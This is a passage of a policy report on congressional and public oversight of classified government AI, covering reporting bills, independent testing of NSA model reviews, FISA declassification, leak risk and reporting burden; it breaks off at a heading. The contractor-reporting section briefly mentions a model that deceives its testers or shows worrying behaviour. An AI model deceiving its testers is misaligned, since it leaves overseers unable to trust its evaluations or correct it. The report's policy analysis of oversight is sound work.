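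Opposition to the secrecy crosses party lines. On September 9, 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Public Citizen, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accept that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework but ask for its standards, structure and operational details. In August, five Democratic senators went further, calling for a public framework written into law in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted on October 13 that the White House had still not released its framework.

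The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the process will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough. Secrecy makes developers more likely to decline. Semafor reported that firms left out of the August briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

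### Independent testers for the NSA

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes a way to check the NSA's decisions. Liu worries that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes, because it both helps write the tests and decides which models meet the threshold. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

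Under the proposal, the Pentagon would assign the testing to federally funded research centers. A developer would give a center access to its model, and the center would run the classified tests on isolated computers and save the logs. It would then report whether the model exceeded the threshold, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists roughly estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

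The centers would be independent of the AI companies, which cannot pay them, but would still depend on agencies that are carrying out the order. Sending each classified report to the intelligence committees at the same time as to the NSA would help, because the director would then have to explain any decision that went against the evidence.

Liu would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so a small water utility could qualify on the same terms as a large bank. The government did not publish clear membership criteria when it set up a cybersecurity partnership with industry in 2021, and it drew the first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies. An official advisory committee later urged the government to clarify how others could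 join.

### What large contractors would have to report

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would get more information from the companies. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent reported on in October 2026, closely resembles Section 1634 of the Senate's defense bill. It has the same $100 million contract threshold, 90-day certifications and 72-hour deadline for the most serious incidents. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules.

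Each company would also have to name who has access to its models' weights and training, and report a serious weakness or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of deciding that the problem was "material". A slow internal review could therefore delay the report for weeks.

Section 1634 gives the Secretary of Defense seven days to pass a contractor's warning to Congress. If Congress chooses the Banks-Gillibrand bill instead, it should keep that duty to warn the armed services committees.

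Both bills treat the company as the source of danger and the Pentagon as the overseer. They would help the Pentagon discover that a spy had copied a model or that a model had deceived its testers, but they wouldn't help anyone discover that the Pentagon was using a sound model for something illegal. A company with a zero-retention contract couldn't report such use. The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI firms signed in September seems to share this limit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, but directors without clearances could not examine classified work.

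### A hypothetical model that ranks people

Suppose the NSA and a frontier AI company secretly adapt a model to rank people abroad for closer surveillance. A dozen cleared engineers from the company train it on intercepted messages and location data. Analysts begin using it four months later, and about forty people know the whole project. This table lists who outside it would find out under the laws in force in December 2026, and under the bills and proposals if Congress adopted them:

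| Rule or overseer | Status | Who would learn, and when | What would let the project escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to inform | Law | Intelligence committees, before it starts if it is significant | The agency decides it is not significant, or withholds details to protect sources and methods |
| Notice of controlled access programs | Law | Intelligence and appropriations committees and party leaders, before the agency creates the compartment | The agency uses an existing compartment, or none |
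| Surveillance court | Law | Its judges, when the government seeks approval for surveillance that involves the model | The surveillance needs no approval, or the government's lawyers leave out the model |
| Inspector general | Existing office | The inspector, then the agency head and Congress, whenever an inquiry finds it | Nobody alerts the inspector, or a senior official stops the inquiry |
| GAO | Existing office | The auditors, then Congress, after an audit | The President exempts the work from a lawsuit over records |
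| S. 4615, novel uses | Bill | Intelligence committees, in the next twice-yearly report | The agency's inventory already lists the capability, or use begins between reports |
| S. 4402, surveillance data | Bill | Intelligence and judiciary committees and two presiding judges, before the model gets raw data collected under the 1978 act | The model reads only other data, or the agency calls it an update |
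| House incident program | Bill | A Pentagon official, promptly after a failure; defense committees, in yearly totals | The model works as intended, or nobody notices that it doesn't |
| Contractor reporting (sec. 1634 and Banks-Gillibrand) | Bills | The Pentagon, within days of a theft or dangerous fault; under sec. 1634, also the armed services committees a week later | No theft or fault occurs, or the company's contracts are too small |
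| Deeks's statute | Proposal | Certain committees, soon after the President signs | Officials decide the model is not high-risk |
| New AI oversight board | Proposal | The board, when the agency proposes the system | The official who must notify the board is not on the access list |

Under current law, a careful agency could probably keep this project from every outside overseer without breaking a specific rule. It would put the work in an existing compartment and use only data that it could collect without the court's approval. The committees would see the compartment's name on the yearly list but might not know that it now contained a new model. The general duty to inform is broad enough to cover the project, and a committee that found out later could fairly accuse the agency of violating it, but the agency would first decide whether the project was significant enough to report. Executive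 Order 14409 wouldn't help, because at most the NSA would learn of a model it already had.

How oversight would work depends largely on the kind of data used. If the engineers trained the model on raw messages collected under the 1978 surveillance act, S. 4402 would be the hardest rule to avoid, and judges as well as legislators would receive the notice. If they used only messages collected abroad under the presidential order and location data bought from brokers, S. 4402 would not apply. The committees would then depend on S. 4615 and the executive branch's view of what is novel.

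A model that works as intended can be as troubling as one that fails. If officials asked it to find foreign journalists who criticize American policy and it found them accurately, the contractor bills would require no report. The House program would count the work as an incident if the model operated outside its legal limits, but someone inside the project would have to recognize this and report it. Deeks's statute might cover the model because exposure could badly damage relations with an ally, but the officials who wanted to use the model would decide whether it met that test.

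Congress could close much of this gap by requiring both the agency and the company to report their joint work and keep records of it. Within 30 days of agreeing to adapt a model using classified data, each would separately notify the intelligence committees of the purpose, the kinds of data and the number of people with access. The company would record every version it delivered, and the agency would log its use of them. An auditor could then compare the two sets of records, which is impossible when an agency works alone. If the company had delivered nine versions and the agency had logs for only six, the auditor would know to ask about the other three.

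The rule would need to cover free trials and informal help as well as paid contracts. An agency and a company determined to deceive Congress could still agree on a false story, so the company's engineers would need a protected way to contact the committees. The rule would also miss an agency that downloaded an open model and adapted it with its own staff. Covering that project would require a duty like the one in S. 4402, which begins when a system gets access to sensitive data. That duty would have to be extended to information collected outside the 1978 act.

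## How much about classified AI could be published?

Most of the proposed notices and inspections would inform only people allowed to see classified information. Voters would still learn little about what their government does with AI. Agencies could tell them more without exposing how any particular system works. There is a precedent in surveillance law, which since 2015 has required officials to review important secret court rulings for release.

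How much an agency can safely publish depends on the kind of information:

| Disclosure | Example | What the public could learn | What an adversary could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and statistics | How many AI systems read raw intercepts | How much agencies rely on AI, and whether failures are rising | The rough scale of the effort; a count that goes from zero to one may give away a new program |
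| Rules and thresholds | The tests a targeting model must pass before use | What officials may do, and whether a known incident broke the rules | Where the limits are, and how to stay just inside them |
| Summaries of individual systems | One model's purpose, test results and faults | Whether the system is lawful and reasonably accurate | Which abilities to hide from and which faults to exploit |
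| Redacted rulings and audits | A judge's opinion on whether a tool is legal | Whether an agency followed the law, and how judges read it | Clues from the facts that surround the deletions |

Counts are usually the safest information to publish and summaries the riskiest, although an adversary may be able to deduce a secret by combining several facts that are harmless on their own.

### The surveillance court's rulings

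In early 2013 only a handful of the surveillance court's opinions were public. A senior intelligence official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify* said that agencies had tried to release more, but that removing the secrets left no intelligible text of any consequence. POGO's *Secret Court Resists Releasing Surveillance Opinions* quotes a similar warning from the court that redaction would leave a remnant "void of much or any useful meaning".

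Both were too pessimistic. In August 2022 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2022) reported that the government had released dozens of opinions and orders, totaling thousands of pages, over the previous nine years. That month the government released the last seven on its list of significant older rulings, six of which it had withheld for security reasons and one through an administrative error. The seven were heavily redacted, but the civil liberties group EFF found new information in them, including that a 2008 order let more FBI officials see Americans' data.

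Many of those releases were voluntary or answered public records requests. A 2015 law made review mandatory for newer rulings. Under *Title 50—War and National Defense* of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must consult the Attorney General and review every ruling that contains a significant interpretation of law. The Director must then publish the ruling "to the greatest extent practicable", with redactions if necessary. If the Director decides that a ruling must stay secret for national security, the government must publish a summary of the legal interpretation instead. The Attorney General writes the summary, which must state that it is not part of the court's opinion. Since 2024 the Director has had 180 days to finish each review.

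The government met that pace in 2025 and then stopped:

| Date of ruling | What the court decided | Released | Days from ruling to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 28, 2025 | Refused an FBI request to use a secret surveillance technique | July 11, 2025 | 164 |
| February 20, 2025 | Refused the first application for surveillance of the drug trade | August 19, 2025 | 180 |
| March 18, 2025 | Renewed the main program of foreign surveillance | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
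| April 9, 2025 | Approved the amended drug application | August 19, 2025 | 132 |
| March 17, 2026 | Renewed the main program again | Still secret on November 28, 2026 | More than 250 |

The main program operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That section lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from American companies and without individual warrants.

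ODNI had already disclosed that the court had approved Section 702 surveillance of the international drug trade. The two drug rulings, which ODNI (2025) released together, made the details of this new practice public. Only the NSA and CIA may use the information collected. The FBI provides technical help but doesn't receive the material for its own work. The court first refused to approve the surveillance because the NSA's and CIA's rules didn't protect Americans' information strictly enough, and the government then changed the rules.

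The January ruling shows that a release can be useful while keeping much secret. Readers can learn that the FBI failed to show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each place or facility the FBI wanted to monitor, but not what the technique was. According to ODNI (2025), many of the deletions cover "specific targets, techniques, and technology", while the legal analysis is public. The announcement gives no figure for how much text officials removed.

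That division would work less well for AI. Whether a model is legal to use may depend on how often it mistakes an American for a foreigner, and an agency could call that error rate a fact about technology. Readers who couldn't see the rate would learn little from a judge's conclusion that it was "acceptable".

### A deadline with no penalty

The March 2026 ruling is the most relevant to AI because it concerns software. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the judge found serious problems with the filtering tools agencies use to search for information on people who have communicated with foreign targets. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, adds that the filters let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records the law requires. The court still approved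 the program for another year.

The ruling was especially useful because Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by May 15, but the administration refused, according to Wyden (2026), a letter to fellow senators. Senator Wyden had to put the court's findings in a separate classified letter and urge colleagues to read it.

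The privacy group EPIC then requested the ruling under the public records law. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reports that ODNI agreed in October to handle the request quickly and then stopped answering. EPIC sued on November 24. In announcing the case, EPIC called the ruling the only legal document keeping the program going.

EPIC counts the 180 days from the date of the ruling, so its deadline is September 13. But under the statute, the 180 days run from the start of the review, and there is no deadline for starting one. A Director who waited until August to start could claim to be on time. That claim would conflict with the administration's own documents, in which, according to VPNLab.io, it promised review "within 180 days of issuance". Congress should still correct the wording before it copies this law for AI.

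It should also change the test for which rulings qualify. A judge could approve a powerful new model by applying settled law, and officials could then decide that the ruling contained no significant interpretation. Patel suggests requiring a declassification review of key rulings on AI in surveillance, which would avoid that argument.

### What yearly statistics reveal

ODNI has published surveillance statistics every year since 2014, first by choice and later also because Congress required many of them. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. The FBI searched the results for information on Americans 7,413 times. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, lists 119,383 such searches in 2022.

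An adversary can do very little with these figures. A foreign official who learns that the United States has about 350,000 targets still doesn't know who they are. But the public can see that the program is growing and that the FBI now searches its data far less often than it used to.

The figures need explanations. In 2025 the NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities to other agencies that asked for them, almost twice as many as in 2024. ODNI noted that the increase came from a single report about foreign hackers trying to get into critical infrastructure. Without that note, the increase would look alarming. Wyden reports that one category of searches, which includes those for American politicians, activists and journalists, also more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI refused to explain why.

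A count also depends on what the software records. If analysts used a filter to find Americans' messages and the system kept no record of a search, the yearly total may have left those searches out. AI could make this undercount much worse. A model that reads every message as it arrives and flags the interesting ones may never run a "search" for an American by name, so the published number could fall while the government examined more Americans' messages.

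AI statistics would therefore need their own units. Agencies could publish how many AI systems can read raw intercepts, how many Americans' messages those systems flagged for an analyst, and how many systems officials suspended because of errors. ODNI's surveillance report explains its counting rules with examples, such as how four orders against one person count as four orders but one target. The counting rules for AI statistics need to be explained with the same care. Where a small number would reveal a new program, the agency could publish a range such as "fewer than ten".

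### Publishing the threshold but not the test

Michelle De Mooy argues in Tech Policy Press that export controls offer a model for publishing rules while protecting methods. A company that sells encryption can learn its obligations by comparing its product with a public technical limit, without seeing the government's secret assessment methods.

De Mooy would apply this to the secret reviews of frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The government would publish the standard of evidence, the possible outcomes and the kinds of ability that lead to a review, such as automated hacking, but keep the test questions secret. It would also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. But soon after President Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the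 government, to stop publishing its assessments.

A numerical limit is harder to set for AI than for encryption. Earlier federal policy set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computation used to train a model. A developer can measure that computation in advance, but can also keep a training run just below the threshold or add dangerous abilities afterward with little extra computation. De Mooy would use such a threshold as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

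The comparison is weaker for AI the government itself uses. An exporter can't obey a rule it hasn't seen, but nobody outside the Pentagon needs to know the passing score for a targeting model to obey the law. Publishing the exact score could also help an enemy estimate how often the model fails. The public has more use for the procedure, including whether anyone outside the program checks the results, who may waive a failed test, and whether a person must review each target. The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, though Patel points out that it doesn't define the "appropriate" human judgment it requires.

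### One system in two versions

The public would learn the most from summaries of individual systems. Patel proposed in 2025 that agencies publish unclassified summaries of the secret AI inventories they compiled under NSM-25, or that Congress require them to do so. Because that memorandum is no longer in effect, Congress would also have to require the inventories. Patel notes that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already publish similar facts about some of their AI. An agency's privacy and civil liberties staff would almost certainly help write the summaries, which would also give them more influence.

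Senator Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4402* (2026), would require a public version of its report on AI that can read raw surveillance data. An entry for an invented NSA system might look like this:

| Field in the bill | Classified version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Name, function and purpose | GRAY HERON translates intercepted calls in Farsi and Azerbaijani and ranks them by likely relevance to nuclear smuggling | The system translates intercepted calls and ranks them for analysts who work on weapons of mass destruction |
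| Testing, monitoring and human review | In tests on 12,000 calls it missed 9 percent of the relevant ones, and 31 percent when speakers switched languages. Analysts listen to every call they cite and recheck 200 low-ranked calls a week | In tests on 12,000 calls it missed 9 percent of the relevant ones, and over three times as many in some conditions. Analysts listen to every call they cite and recheck 200 low-ranked calls a week |
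| Developer | Company A built the model and the NSA retrained it | An American company built the model and the NSA retrained it |
| Training data, suitability and limitations | 40,000 calls from two named phone networks, some with Americans on the line. Suitable for ranking calls but not for identifying speakers. Unreliable on satellite phones | 40,000 intercepted calls, some with Americans on the line. Suitable for ranking calls but not for identifying speakers. Unreliable on some equipment |
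| First access to raw data | April 6, 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| Extent of access | Can read, but not alter, all Section 702 calls on weapons of mass destruction | The same |
| Other data sources | Customer records from the intelligence service of Country B | Records from a foreign partner |
| Earlier reports and court rulings | Officials had not told the committees or the judges about the system. The court has not ruled on it | The same |
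| Anything else officials think necessary | Nothing | Nothing |

The NSA would remove the code name because a foreign spy could match it to a leaked document or a careless job advertisement. A permanent public number, such as "System 14", would still let readers follow the system from one report to the next. The agency would also have to remove both languages, because smugglers could switch to a third. It can keep the subject, since ODNI already lists weapons of mass destruction among the approved topics of Section 702 surveillance.

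Smugglers could use the detail about switching languages to avoid detection. But deleting the whole result would make the model look better than it is, so the public version keeps the warning and omits the cause. It treats satellite phones the same way for the same reason.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the two phone networks. If their operators learned that the NSA had access, they would look for it and close it. Naming Country B could end the cooperation that produced the records. Publishing the exact starting date might help smugglers connect a failed shipment with the calls that revealed it, but publishing only a three-month period probably wouldn't.

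The company's name is the most doubtful deletion. Publishing it could expose its engineers to foreign spies, but eight companies have already announced agreements to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. If Company A had publicly announced this work, the NSA would have little reason to withhold the name.

The public would learn from the row on earlier reports that the NSA had run a model on raw calls without informing the judges who supervise the surveillance. This is probably the most important fact in the entry. Nothing in the row would help a smuggler, so an agency that deleted it would be protecting itself from embarrassment.

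### Would the summaries become boilerplate?

The NSA could instead publish two sentences stating that an AI system assists its analysts and undergoes rigorous testing with human oversight. Both could be true, but they would apply to almost any government system. Patel has the same worry about Deeks's call for the military to explain its use of AI to the public. Patel thinks the explanations could be valuable or boilerplate, depending on their detail, and is "not optimistic" because these agencies are so fond of secrecy.

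ODNI's announcements support the worry. In July, August and September 2025, it explained its redactions to three sets of documents in almost the same words. Each time, including when it released the renewal ruling (ODNI, 2025), it warned that disclosure would help adversaries "change their behaviors and avoid detection". A reader can't tell from these explanations why officials removed any particular passage.

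The rulings themselves are much more informative, largely because judges wrote them to settle disputes about particular facts. The agency can delete sentences but can't replace them with vaguer ones. An agency would write its own AI summaries, so they are more likely than the rulings to turn into boilerplate.

Required fields would help if they called for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. An agency can answer "How did you test it?" with general claims about rigor, but "What share of relevant calls did it miss?" calls for a number. S. 4402 has good fields, but it doesn't clearly require the public version to answer each one. It should, and it should also require officials who withhold an answer to mark the omission and give a reason specific to that field. Even then the answers could be wrong, as many were in the civilian inventories that GAO audited.

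Agencies could also write the public version first. The intelligence official who was pessimistic about redaction in 2013 thought that a "tearline" format "might work". This format separates the general findings from the more secret details, so officials can release the findings without having to redact the details. The official thought it would be awkward for agencies to tell judges how to format their opinions, but an agency can easily use this format for its own report.

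Deadlines are necessary but weak, as the overdue ruling shows. De Mooy proposes that a missed report trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress, and that repeated failures put the whole process up for renewal. Congress could also withhold part of the Director's travel budget until the report arrives, which would be better than switching off a useful system because a report is late. S. 4402 also doesn't require the later notices about new systems to be public, which is a further gap.

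Outside review of the redactions would do the most to prevent boilerplate. The reviewer would need both versions and could conclude that officials had cut too much if the public entry would be equally true of a different system. Several bodies could do this. ODNI gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board the classified version of the March 2025 ruling, although the board had lost its quorum by then. GAO would be a more reliable choice if Congress gave it the necessary access.

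The reviewer probably shouldn't have power to publish over the President's objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* explains that forced disclosure could override the President's decisions about what is secret, raising a separation-of-powers question. The 2015 law avoids most of that conflict by letting the Director redact or withhold a ruling. An AI law could also leave the final decision with the Director, but require the reviewer to send the committees a list of every deletion it thinks is unjustified and publish how many there are. If the reviewer disputed thirty deletions in a report on twelve systems, the public would know that the reviewer thought officials were hiding more than they needed to, and the committees would know which passages to ask about.

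## Would reporting and inspection endanger security?

Notices, inspections and public summaries would require agencies to share information they now keep within a small group. Officials and executive branch lawyers have resisted such sharing for decades, arguing that it leads to leaks and that Congress has limited power to order it. AI raises the further concerns that a spy could steal the model itself and that slow reviews could help China.

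### Who leaks?

A single leak can lead an enemy to avoid a surveillance method, damage relations with an ally or get someone killed (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process*, 2024). To a program manager, an overseer adds that risk without helping the program. Members of Congress often talk to reporters, and they have no clearance that an agency could revoke. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) quotes one department press officer as saying "we just assume that anything given to the Hill will be leaked".

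The available evidence suggests that most leaks come from the executive branch. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first half of 1986 and traced 9 percent of them, about 13, to Congress. The committee never published the study and had an interest in the result. In April 1986, its chairman had already blamed executive branch officials for most leaks (Engelberg 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). POGO's *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers* cites George Tenet, a former CIA director with little reason to favor Congress, for the claim that 95 percent of leaks come from the executive branch.

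These shares make Congress look safer than it is, because far more people in the executive branch know secrets. A press article from the mid-1980s, *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*, put the number of people cleared for the most sensitive intelligence at 125,000 to 185,000. If 2,000 people in Congress had similar access, their 13 leaks would come to 6.5 per thousand people, compared with roughly one per thousand for everyone else.

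But most cleared employees are analysts, technicians and soldiers who rarely deal with reporters. Pozen finds that leaking is far more common among senior officials. In a Harvard survey from the same period, 42 percent of the senior officials who responded admitted leaking to the press at least once. Only half of those contacted responded, though, and the survey didn't ask whether the leaked information was classified. A fair test would compare the leak rates of members of Congress and political appointees, but nobody has published the figures needed to do this.

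Criminal cases don't settle the question either. Agencies reported 88 suspected leaks to the Justice Department in 2018, up from 18 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The FBI investigates only a few such reports and identifies a suspect in fewer still. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (2019) is meant to list every leak case since 1778, but it can include only those the government pursued.

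The best-known betrayals came from people inside the agencies. Pistillo and colleagues list Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Army analyst Chelsea Manning, and the contractors Edward Snowden and Harold Martin. None of them worked for an oversight body. Five famous cases can't establish a rate, but all five had working access to files, which an overseer reading a summary would not have.

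Congress has had its own security embarrassments. James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security, was responsible for protecting the committee's secrets. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about repeated contacts with reporters, though he was not convicted of leaking. In two other investigations of leaks from 2017, prosecutors sought the phone and email records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staffers but charged nobody with leaking.

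Most of those staffers came under suspicion only because they had learned the secret shortly before a newspaper printed it. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General warned that seeking records on this basis could discourage legitimate oversight. An aide who expects the FBI to examine their phone records after every leak may prefer not to read the report. Since September 2024, Justice Department policy has required prosecutors to alert the department's leaders before seeking such records, which should at least prevent casual requests.

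### What a few more readers add

Suppose that each person who knows about a secret program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. With 400 people on the access list, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 3.9 percent. Adding eight overseers would raise it to about 4.0 percent.

The result changes with the size of the program and the assumed behavior of the overseers:

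| Case | Existing access | Added access | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 400 people | 400 | 8 overseers | 2 percent |
| Small compartment | 20 | 8 overseers | 40 percent |
| Program with 400 people, where overseers are ten times as likely to leak | 400 | Equal to 80 ordinary readers | 20 percent |
| Fifty programs with 400 people each, all seen by the same overseers | 20,000 | 400 (8 overseers times 50 programs) | 2 percent on average, but one overseer could expose all fifty |

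The simple comparison is misleading in the last case, because a disloyal engineer can betray one program, while a disloyal overseer could quickly betray all fifty. The average risk is the same 2 percent, but the worst outcome is much worse. Agencies are therefore right to care more about who the overseers are and how much detail each one sees than about adding eight names to a long list.

Limiting the number of readers too strictly also weakens oversight. Lederman (2008), in *Is There Any Way to Fix Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Operations?*, recounts Representative Jane Harman's explanation of how Congress learned about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Officials gave eight members the basic outline, told them not to discuss it with staff or colleagues, and assured them that it was legal. Members in that position can't get independent legal or technical advice, which would be an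 even greater handicap with AI.

Pozen cites a study by law professor Kathleen Clark, which found that members of Congress are significantly more likely than their staff to reveal secrets. That finding supports giving access to two technical aides before giving it to twenty more members. Clark has also proposed letting committee leaders who receive restricted briefings consult cleared committee staff, and Point of Order (2011), a blog on congressional law, broadly supports the idea.

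### A list worth stealing

A spy who wants to learn what secret AI programs America has must now get into many separate compartments. A complete inventory would put that information in one place. If it included suppliers, test failures and known weaknesses, it would also show the spy which systems to attack and how.

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the potential thieves as national cyber-espionage organizations with more than 1,000 staff, including hackers, recruiters of human agents and experts in tampering with hardware. After more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't check it, but agencies would be foolish to plan as if it were wrong.

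However, agencies already hold most of this information in contracts, budgets, yearly lists of compartments and, at the Pentagon, an AI inventory. The added danger comes from combining the details and sending copies to more offices. Congress could avoid much of this danger by requiring only a central index that gives each system's number, general purpose, responsible official and latest test date. Each program would keep the details, and a separate office would hold the key that matches numbers to names. Someone who stole the index could learn, for example, that twelve systems read intercepts, but not which companies built them or what errors they make.

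Theft of a model is a separate risk, and reports need not increase it. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights could easily copy them, according to AI Frontiers. But an overseer can learn how often the model fails without having the weights, and an inspector can query the model without downloading it. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that most work, even at AI labs, doesn't require direct access to the weights.

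Inspection can also improve security. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. It also monitored staff for unusual behavior and used independent audits to find violations of its security rules. An inspector checking a model's logs might notice, for example, that someone had copied 40,000 files at midnight.

The index would still be a new target, and a count of secret systems by purpose would reveal something about American priorities. That risk seems acceptable for a short index on an isolated network, but it would be much harder to justify for a searchable database of every model's faults.

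### Harmless facts that add up

Suppose the Navy publishes the number of AI systems it uses to track submarines, and the number rises from zero to one. A contract notice names a company that specializes in underwater microphones, and the company advertises for engineers at a particular base. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they could reveal what the Navy has built and where. Security officials call this the mosaic problem. AI makes it worse, because a foreign agency can use a model to read every contract notice and job advertisement the government publishes.

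Reporters already piece together secrets by combining public information with sources outside the government. Pozen notes that officials often suspect a traitor when a journalist has done only this. So the danger is real, but some supposed leaks did not come from inside the government.

Almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others, so an agency could use the mosaic argument to withhold everything. The argument is also much weaker against a classified report to a committee than against publication, because a spy would first have to obtain the report.

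Congress could require an agency that withheld a harmless-looking fact to tell the committees, in secret, which other facts could be combined with it and what the combination would reveal. In the Navy example, the agency could point to the contract notice and the job advertisement, and the public report could then give one total for all naval AI. If the agency couldn't describe a plausible combination, it would have to publish the fact.

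The agency should review each release alongside earlier ones, since an adversary will read them all. Even a careful reviewer can't know everything the adversary has collected, so anything published will carry some risk.

### Ways to limit exposure

Congress already has many of the necessary safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have no more than two cleared personal aides, and those aides cannot have access to compartmented intelligence. Most senators may also have no more than two, but members of certain committees may have a third. The House keeps top secret and special access material in certified secure rooms, and senators may not store it in their personal offices. Congress also has procedures for recording who receives particular documents.

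For especially sensitive intelligence other than covert action, the executive branch sometimes follows a custom, with no basis in statute, of briefing only the "Four Corners", the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Briefing every senator and two aides for each would inform 300 people instead of four, so Congress has a wide range of options for how widely to share reports.

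These measures would each reduce the risk of reporting on, say, a targeting model, but they would also make oversight harder:

| Measure | How it would work for a targeting model | What it protects | Cost to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Aides read the report in a secure room and leave their notes there | Documents that someone could lose, copy or hack | Slow work, and no easy way to consult other experts |
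| Small cleared staff | Four technical aides serve both parties | The number of people who know | Heavy dependence on those four aides |
| Tiered detail | The whole committee sees the purpose and error rate, but only the aides see which conditions cause errors | The facts most useful to an enemy | Members may not know what to ask |
| Delayed report | The full account of a raid arrives after it ends | The operation in progress | Overseers learn of a mistake too late to stop it |
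| On-site inspection | Inspectors test the model and read logs on the command's own computers, and take away only their findings | Weights, training data and raw logs | The command may watch the tests or restrict what inspectors see |

Tiered detail and on-site inspection look like the best combination, because they protect the most valuable information while keeping the committee informed. Malik and colleagues similarly answer the objection that their notices would expose military secrets by pointing out that the evidence would stay with the agency. Delay has the most serious drawbacks and should have a fixed end date, because an agency could otherwise describe any embarrassing program as an operation still in progress.

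These measures would not stop a determined leaker from remembering a fact and repeating it. POGO also recommends training cleared congressional staff to recognize foreign spies, the way intelligence agencies train their own employees.

### The race with China

Even a flawless reporting system in Washington would offer little protection if China deployed better military AI first. Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that the race to superintelligence, AI significantly more capable than people at every task, was "already on", and cited Chinese infrastructure plans worth roughly $250 billion, adjusted for local prices. On this view, even a few weeks' delay for review could matter.

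Review delays could add up. If a company replaced its model four times a year and every version had to wait 30 days for review, users would spend about 120 days a year without the newest version. They would still have the previous one, so the loss would depend on how much better the new one was.

Most of the proposals, however, don't require agencies to delay deployment. An agency can send a notice on the day it deploys a model, and inspectors can examine the model while people use it. The objection that oversight causes delay is strongest against requiring a months-long inspection before every deployment. A waiting period makes most sense for a system that can use force without a person's approval, because a mistake there could be irreversible. The President should still be able to waive the waiting period in an emergency, but should have to notify Congress within 48 hours.

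Harris and Harris don't treat speed as a reason to avoid oversight. They want strong controls, similar to the nuclear chain of command, to ensure that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. They also argue that the United States has no lead to lose until its labs are secure. By that reasoning, uncovering a spy or a stolen model could be well worth the delay.

### Reports take people

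The people who can explain a model's test results are often the same people who should be fixing the model, so reporting could make it less safe by taking up their time. Congress also tends to add reporting requirements faster than it removes them, and different committees may ask for nearly the same facts in different formats.

If the Pentagon had to report on all 378 of its AI uses twice a year, and each report took 20 hours, the work would take 15,120 hours a year. That is between seven and eight full-time employees, more than twice the staff that the department's responsible AI office had in February 2026. If one use in ten were high-risk and the Pentagon reported only on those, at 40 hours per report, the work would fall to 3,040 hours, or about one and a half employees. The hours are guesses, but the number of systems covered clearly matters more than the length of each report.

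Evidence from other industries supports this selectivity. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven sets of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a government-enforced regime for AI developers, with audits and in-person inspections, would provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden, and they recommended matching the requirements to the risk. They were writing about security at private companies, so the burden on a secret government program could be quite different.

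Congress could also use one form for all the committees, let agencies export figures directly from their logs, and end each reporting duty after five years unless Congress renews it. If an agency says it can't spare anyone to count a targeting model's errors, that is a more serious problem than the reporting burden. Congress should therefore consider the burden when it designs and funds reporting laws, but the burden doesn't justify exempting the most dangerous systems.

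### Can Congress demand the president's secrets?

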